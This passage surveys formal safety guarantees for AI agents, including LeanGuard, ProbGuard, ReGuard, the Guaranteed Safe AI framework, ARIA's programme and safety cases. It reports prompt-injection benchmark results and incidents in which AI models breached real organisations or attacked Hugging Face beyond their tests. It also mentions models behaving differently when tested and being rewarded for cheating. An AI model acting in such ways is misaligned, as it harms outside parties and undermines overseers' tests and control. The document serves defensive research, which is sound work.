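*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) reduces perception error by taking facts from the tools' own databases instead of the transcript. It then checks each call against a policy written in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can verify mathematical proofs. In an online shop, the policy might require that the customer owns the order and has confirmed the exact exchange being made. The confirmation has to come through a trusted screen and works only once, so neither the agent nor a malicious note in a tool's output can supply it.

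A rule can also refer to the past, for instance by requiring that an agent look up a flight before cancelling it. LeanGuard permits a call only if at least one rule authorises it, every applicable requirement holds and no rule forbids it. It blocks the call if the data for any of these checks are missing or malformed.

Sankar and colleagues prove that every call LeanGuard admits satisfies the policy's formal meaning. The guarantee involves no probabilities, needs no logs, and holds for any language model, provided that the databases are read faithfully and every consequential call passes through the checker. But LeanGuard doesn't compute where a permitted call might lead. If a sequence of permitted calls can end in harm, someone has to notice this and write a rule against it. The shield of Baheri and Wei instead works backwards from the harmful states.

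The proof also can't detect a missing or mistaken rule. A language model drafted the rules from the written policies, and people corrected them. For the retail, airline and telecom tasks in τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, this produced 45 rules for 43 tools, in 583 lines of Lean.

The tests used five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. The agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data, in 28 episodes, without LeanGuard and none with it. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the agent was told only that a call had been blocked. When it was also given the violated rule and a hint, success was 70.9%, which was not significantly different from the unguarded rate.

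The largest of the five models also judged whether each episode, including its own, broke the original written policy. It flagged 9.7% of episodes without LeanGuard and 6.5% with LeanGuard and hints. An audit of the 88 episodes flagged with LeanGuard and hints found that sometimes the judge had ignored evidence available to LeanGuard, sometimes the Lean policy lacked the requirement, and sometimes the record of the customer's confirmation was wrong. The experiments used a language model to simulate the trusted confirmation screen, which introduced perception error into LeanGuard's evidence.

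On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, the results depended heavily on what the agent was allowed to do. LeanGuard gave it permission to read data but not to change any:

| Measure | Unguarded | With LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Success of malicious requests to the agent | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Success of instructions hidden in data | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

Much of the protection may therefore come from the agent being unable to do most of its job. The telecom tasks are a fairer test, since they rarely require changes. On those tasks, the success rate of malicious requests fell from 55.1% to 2.4% with LeanGuard, and the agents completed about 75% of harmless tasks with or without it. Some attacks cause harm through the agent's reply to the user, which LeanGuard doesn't check. In customer service and travel, these attacks succeeded in 30.2% of episodes with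 LeanGuard and 41.0% without it.

Without LeanGuard, malicious requests succeeded more often against the 9B model (74.4%) than against the 0.8B model (46.7%) or the 27B model (40.3%). Results from very small agents may therefore understate how often a more capable agent would carry out an attack.

Sankar and colleagues also search for the nearest permitted version of a blocked call. For example, if an account has spent 60 of a 100-unit budget, the software could reduce a proposed payment of 70 to 40 and prove that the policy permits the new amount. The search found a correction that it could prove was permitted for 88 of the 252 blocked calls that changing values might have fixed, typically in 2 milliseconds. This is similar to how a barrier filter picks the nearest safe action, but someone must define which changes preserve the user's intention. The search ran on recorded episodes, so the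 agents never received the corrections.

LeanGuard is one of several recent systems that enforce rules outside the language model. According to Sankar and colleagues, Progent restricts each agent to the permissions it needs, CaMeL prevents untrusted data from steering the program, and FORGE expresses policies in a logic language called Datalog. They single out LeanGuard's proved corrections and its proof that the checker matches the policy's formal meaning.

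### Predicting harm from past runs

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), originally called Pro2Guard, is designed to warn of harm before any rule is broken. It also reduces each run to true-or-false facts, but it learns a Markov chain without separate actions, which gives the probability of moving from one state to the next under the agent's usual behaviour. For example, if a household robot has left the kitchen with the stove on, the software computes the probability that the robot will return in time. It intervenes when the probability of staying safe falls below a threshold.

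This chain models the controller and the environment together, so changing the language model requires new data. A prompt injection can also make the agent behave differently than it did in the recorded runs, and the prediction may then be wrong. Baheri and Wei avoid this by learning only how the environment responds to each tool call.

The statistical guarantee is that, with enough data, the predicted probability of staying safe is within a chosen error of the true probability, with a chosen confidence. At an error of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, the true risk could be 15% when the predicted risk is 5%. The guarantee doesn't cover how safe the agent will be after a warning, because the chain describes its behaviour without warnings.

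The experiments didn't meet even these conditions. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used 30 recorded runs per scenario, but their analysis calls for at least 185 in the driving tests and 530 in the household tests. They say that they wanted to see whether the warnings were useful with little data, and that the learned models are not certified.

In the household tests, an agent based on GPT-4o mini performed simulated chores:

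| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop if the probability of safety is below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Warn the model if it is below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stop if it is below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |

Warning the model at the 90% threshold was safer and more useful than stopping it at the 50% threshold. But the warning is only text added to the prompt, and the model can ignore it.

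The driving tests used Apollo, a self-driving system that isn't based on a language model. With a threshold of 30%, ProbGuard gave no false alarms on safe drives and warned of violations between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, depending on the scenario. Raising the threshold to 70% increased the longest warning to 38.66 seconds, but every safe drive then triggered an alarm, so the longer warning isn't evidence of better prediction.

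### Learning how to recover

A warning or a halt is not enough for an agent that is steering a car towards an obstacle. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, therefore train a guardrail called ReGuard to detect danger and choose a recovery action. Let ℓ be the margin to failure, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a shopping budget. The value of the agent's current situation z is

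V(z) = max over policies of the smallest ℓ at any future time

ReGuard estimates a value for a representation of the text the agent has read and written. As in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a negative value means that no policy can avoid failure. ReGuard also estimates the value that would result from each proposed action. If that estimate is positive, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, ReGuard substitutes its own.

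Pandya and colleagues estimate these values by reinforcement learning in a simulator, using a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama. If the values were exact and each action had a single known outcome, the filter would keep the system safe whenever it started in a state from which safety is possible. But nobody has proved that the learned values are correct or put a bound on their error.

If outcomes were random, even exact values would not let the filter limit the probability of harm, because the formula for scoring actions averages over possible outcomes. Suppose a purchase has a 90% chance of leaving the shopper's final balance $10 within budget and a 10% chance of leaving it $5 over. The expected margin is $8.50, so the filter permits the purchase. To limit the probability of going over budget, the filter would have to compute it, as Baheri and Wei's shield does.

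In a simulated driving task, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A similar controller with access to the true state reached the goal safely in 85.2% and failed in 13.2%. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no training for this task, failed in 59.4%. ReGuard rarely rejected safe actions, but it overestimated its ability to recover. It flagged only 56% of the actions after which its recovery policy failed to prevent a crash.

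Pandya and colleagues also compared ReGuard with a guardrail that predicts only whether the next action will cause immediate failure. The simulation ended whenever this guardrail stopped the agent, so the guarded agent had the lowest failure rate but completed no more runs than the unguarded one. Adding a separate recovery policy didn't help much, because the guardrail often detected the danger too late. The short-sighted barrier filter has the same weakness when the brakes are limited.

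In a simulated shopping task, the trained guardrail ReGuard had to bring an agent's overfull cart under $50 before checkout, with a limited number of changes. ReGuard and GPT-4o, which had no special training, each succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, while a Llama model with 8 billion parameters succeeded from five. Eight cases are too few to rank the methods.

In the final test, the researchers gave ReGuard the correct steering action, but it could only advise a simulated driver, played by another language model. The test therefore mainly measured whether ReGuard could persuade the driver. Its advice reduced the failure rate from 54.7% to 25.4%. For a driver that followed advice only when it seemed urgent, the rate fell from 67.8% to 57.1%.

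## The dispute over guarantees for general-purpose AI

To certify a tool-calling agent, someone has to list the facts that matter for safety and every possible outcome of each call. An engineer can do this for six tools in a simulated file system, but a general-purpose AI system might both advise patients and design molecules, and nobody has a list that covers both. Researchers disagree about whether anyone could prove such a system safe, and about how much it would help to prove only parts of it safe.

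### A world model, a specification and a verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue that developers of high-risk AI should have to supply a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

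Formally, the world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification gives each pair of policy and world model a score between 0 and 1, such as the probability of avoiding harm. The verifier computes or bounds that score. Robust Markov decision processes and Baheri and Wei's certificate both fit this description. The certificate's world model consists of predicates, listed outcomes and confidence sets.

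Dalrymple and colleagues consider tests alone insufficient because testers can miss rare failures and a system might recognise a test and behave differently. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. But the loads on a bridge are much easier to predict than the effects of a general-purpose AI system.

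They grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Lower levels | Middle levels | Highest levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None (0); a black-box simulator trained on data (1) | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people made (2); causal models that experts have fully audited (3) | A model proved consistent with the laws of physics (4); no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world (5) |
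| Specification (0–7) | None (0); the intuitions of human judges (1); a rule in ordinary language that an AI interprets (2) | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties (3); logic that uses neural networks to recognise concepts (4); parts that an AI wrote and people audited (5) | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties (6); everything people might want in any context (7) |
| Verifier (0–10) | None (0); various kinds of testing (1–3) | Automated searches for failures (4–5), some of which would eventually cover every input (6–7) | A known limit on what remains uncovered (8); a proven bound on the probability of failure (9); a proof short enough for people to read (10) |

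They consider only the top three verifier levels strong enough, but a high level in one part doesn't make up for a low level in another. For example, a flawless proof about a black-box simulator shows only that the simulator predicts no harm.

Existing tools verify control loops with at most about a thousand neurons, so they can't directly prove properties of a frontier model. Dalrymple and colleagues instead propose having an untrusted AI produce a plan or program together with a proof, which a small checker would then verify. A few hundred lines of code can check a proof, even when finding it was extremely hard. People would then need to understand the checker, the specification and the world model, but not the AI.

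Another option is to extract an algorithm from a trained network and verify the algorithm. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker describes what they call a toy example, in which software turned a network trained to add numbers into Python code, and researchers then proved the code correct for all numbers. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that modelling the world will often be easier than extracting a policy, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays it well.

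### Uncertainty about the world model

The world model is not expected to be exactly right, so the proposal allows for two kinds of uncertainty. Bayesian uncertainty assigns a probability to each candidate model and updates it as data arrive. Knightian uncertainty applies when there is no good basis for such probabilities, so the world model contains a set of possibilities and the verifier has to check the worst of them.

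The choice between averaging over models and using the worst case can decide whether an action passes. Suppose an agent asks an employee to approve a damaging change, and the chance of a mistaken approval is 1%, 5% or 40% under three models of how employees respond. The engineer weights the models at 70%, 25% and 5%, so the average is about 4% and the request passes a 5% limit. If the engineer can't justify the weights, the verifier must use 40%, and the request fails.

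Dalrymple and colleagues suggest the second approach, which they call nondeterminism, for human behaviour. An accurate and understandable model of a person may be impossible to build, but a model can list what a person might do, and the verifier can check every possibility. The same system can use strong models for its sensors and weaker ones for people.

They also give a simple way to account for a wrong model. If a policy provably meets the specification for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the policy meets the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 0.1%, this lower bound is 37% after 1,000 steps. Raising that bound to 95% would require ε to be at most about 1 in 20,000.

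Justifying ε is the hard part. An estimate from ordinary use may not hold for a capable agent that searches for the best plan according to the model, because that search favours plans whose benefits or safety the model overestimates. The trained barrier described earlier had the same weakness when training steered the vehicle towards the strip where the barrier was wrong. Errors can also be shared across cases, since a model that misjudges a drug interaction will do so for every patient who takes both drugs.

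Dalrymple and colleagues want software to compare the model's predictions with what happens and to hand control to a trusted backup system when the two diverge. This works if the divergence can be detected before the harm occurs. It would help with a power grid that drifts slowly, but not with an email that has already persuaded someone to send money.

### Modelling people, biology and society

Critics doubt that an adequate world model is possible. Biology has no complete set of rules that would let a program derive how a new molecule will affect a human body. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about that body. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another FAR.AI talk, says one such proposal would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Societies are even harder to model, because people change their behaviour in response to the AI and to each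 other.

Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that someone has to measure. But they have three replies to the general objection.

The first is that the model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model leads to a weak guarantee instead of a false one. This is right as long as the stated uncertainty is wide enough to contain the truth, but it is hard to know how wide that is in a field where researchers are still discovering new mechanisms.

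Their second reply is that an AI could only threaten humanity if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This doesn't seem to follow, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a verifier has to rule out every plan that causes harm. An agent can also correct its plan as it goes, much as a feedback controller can steer a car with a crude model of its tyres. Any model the agent does have may be spread across billions of weights in a form nobody can audit.

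Finally, they point out that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so that regulators and the public can challenge them. They argue that if no model is good enough to show that a system will meet a specification, then presumably no other method can show it either. This is a fair point against anyone who claims certainty from testing, but it doesn't show that all approaches need equally detailed beliefs. Showing that an agent without network access can't send email requires far less knowledge of the world than showing that none of an agent's emails will hurt anyone.

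### Writing down what counts as harm

The methods in the earlier sections treat harm as a set of states, such as a car touching a wall. Many harms don't fit this description. Whether a medical treatment harmed a patient depends on how the patient would have fared otherwise, which the patient's current state doesn't show. Whether a message was a lie depends on what its author believed.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a definition of harm based on causal models, which represent what would have happened under a different choice. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and each context has a default utility that represents what is normal. An action causes harm if the outcome's utility is below the default and some other action would have led to a better outcome.

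Suppose the default is 0.8, an untreated patient would end up at 0.3, and a drug brings the patient to 0.6. If the only alternative was no treatment, the drug did no harm. But if a second drug would have brought the patient to 0.7, the definition counts the first drug as harmful, even though it helped. If the default is 0.5, neither drug counts as harmful. Whether a drug counts as harmful therefore depends on which alternatives are listed and which default someone chooses. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting point and describe applying it in a complex world model as "to put it mildly, a challenge".

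A simpler substitute that tracks harm well in ordinary situations can stop doing so when a capable system optimises against it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Learning the specification from human choices doesn't fully solve this, because most kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts, are consistent with many different sets of preferences.

The proponents' most convincing reply is that many useful specifications are much easier to write. An engineer can formally define a collision, which is the only definition a specification for the whole car needs, even though nobody can formally define which images show a pedestrian. Dalrymple and colleagues also list devices that would need little specification, such as a computer that provably rejects logins without the right credentials and a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

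A program can check a rule that blocks a fixed list of DNA sequences, because the rule concerns only text. Elsewhere in the paper, Dalrymple and colleagues propose an AI that would reject any sequence that could be used to produce something harmful. Proving that this AI works would be harder, because it would require the theory of biology that critics say doesn't exist.

### How much a cautious guarantee would permit

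If the world model includes everything that might happen, the verifier may reject almost every action. For example, a car travelling at 30 km/h that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs about 7 metres to stop. If the model allows every pedestrian to step into the road at any moment, the car can't pass anyone on the pavement at that speed and would have to drive very slowly along every busy street. If the model excludes sudden steps, the car can drive normally, but the proof no longer covers a pedestrian who suddenly steps out.

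The problem is worse for an agent that communicates. If the model allows a person to do anything after reading an email, the worst case is always terrible, so the agent may not send any email. Counting only the harm beyond what would have happened without the email doesn't help, because the model also allows the person to behave well if no email arrives.

Proponents reply that a guarantee can cover a narrower task or a shorter period. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car should meet a full specification in the conditions it was designed for and a smaller core specification everywhere else. An AI system could also run for a limited time, then shut down or switch to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. Verifying a short period is easier but can miss harms that develop slowly, just as a filter that checks one step at a time can approve every action until a crash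 is unavoidable.

Narrow systems also have to compete with general ones. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* says that replacing generally capable AI with formally verified tools would be uncompetitive. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that most of the work is done only once. After researchers have written good specifications and built verification tools, checking each new system should take little work, whereas developers have to repeat thorough testing for every model. The speaker in *Provably Safe AI* would legally ban artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, as countries ban the sale of drugs without them. Such a ban would remove the competitive disadvantage only if the main AI-producing countries all adopted it.

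### ARIA's change of course

Of the projects described here, Safeguarded AI is the largest test of these ideas. It is a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Dalrymple launched it to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through a verified "gatekeeper".

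ARIA has since dropped much of that plan. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, it cancelled the selection of a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the necessary abilities soon, and that he would probably have chosen no team anyway. The £18 million set aside for this work went to mathematical tools instead.

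ARIA also cancelled a planned second round of funding for physical applications, though the first-round projects continue. One has built mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains after interviewing more than 80 people in the industry. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A safer way of deploying AI reduces risk less if anyone can get a dangerous model and deploy it another way.

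Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new programme thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann judges that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It is developing an open-source toolkit with a common language for models of software and physical systems, a database that can require a checked proof before accepting a claim, and ways for people to review specifications that AI agents have drafted. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page also announces £22 million for eight projects on proofs for widely used software and hardware, including systems for containing AI agents. In August 2026 ARIA was reviewing further applications in quarterly batches and expected to fund only a few.

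ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the lack of political agreement, so it is not evidence that the mathematics failed. But the change moved the programme towards problems where the objections above are weakest, because a program's behaviour follows from its code and hardware much more directly than a patient's follows from biology. Ammann cites a precedent in HACMS, an earlier US defence programme in which verified components such as the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system) withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter.

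Some critics also support using AI to produce verified software. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* is broadly in favour of it, but doesn't consider it a substitute for making general AI safe.

### When the isolation assumption is false

A proof about software assumes that the hardware runs it correctly and that the system is set up as described. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have compromised formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware. In the long term, they propose building verified systems from the hardware up, with sensors and processors that provably reveal tampering. This would reduce the risk that the proof's assumptions fail, but someone would still have to install the equipment and connect it correctly.

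In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests (Anadolu Agency, July 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The tests were misconfigured, which allowed the models to reach outside systems.

Even an error-free proof that the AI model in such a test could harm nothing outside it would not have applied to these runs if the proof assumed that the test was isolated. In terms of reachable sets, the model of the test environment would have contained only simulated targets, while the true environment also contained real ones. Isolation is especially important in a cybersecurity test because the test may reward behaviour that would be harmful elsewhere.

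If isolation fails with probability p, the bound on total risk is p plus the proof's own risk limit ε. Wrong predicates add to the bound in a tool-calling agent's certificate in the same way. With ε at one in a million and p at 1%, the total is about 1%. Lowering ε to one in a billion would leave it at about 1%, so the developer would do better to check the isolation.

Proponents could reasonably answer that this is a case for more verification. A tool that checked the network settings against a formal rule might have caught the mistake. But the tool would have to check the settings in use, and the rule would have to cover every connection. Ammann lists the first condition as an open problem, and people who rely on a proof need good reason to believe that it applies to the system they are using.

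Developers can also add safeguards that don't depend on isolation. If two safeguards each fail 1% of the time, both fail together only 0.01% of the time when their failures are independent, but still 1% of the time when the same configuration mistake disables both. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model attacked the software platform Hugging Face while trying to complete a task. After the incident, OpenAI concluded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that developers shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, has its strongest models try to break out of containment, and monitors most uses of its frontier models inside and outside the company.

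### Safety cases

If a guarantee depends on how people configure and monitor a system, the evidence for it can't all be mathematical. Other industries deal with this by writing safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for AI developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

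The dispute is mainly over how much of a safety case has to be proved. A safety case has to justify the assumptions that a proof takes as given. For a cybersecurity test, it might use a proof that the firewall blocks all outside traffic, an inspection showing that the firewall is running with the verified settings, and a record of alarm drills showing that staff would notice a breach. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves call for safety cases with quantitative guarantees, which can draw on theory, tests or both.

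OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes applying this approach to training. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star".

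The proposed guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested. This tracking matters because test results are misleading if a model behaves well only in tests. The guidelines don't cover the use of models after training.

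According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese report on the guidelines, several senior managers should review each safety case, and each should be able to veto the training run. A run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. The named reviewers are research leaders, the head of safety and the chief scientist, who all work for the company that wants to train the model. Using a proof checker would avoid this conflict of interest, but it wouldn't show whether the specification is sensible or the alarm drills were realistic.

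By November 2026 OpenAI had reported that it used safety cases and required models to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and from there to the public. In September it had acknowledged that safety cases for AI would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new and complex behaviour. Evidence that one model behaves well may therefore say little about how its successor will behave. A proof about the sandbox could still apply to the new model, provided the proof covers every outcome that model can cause.
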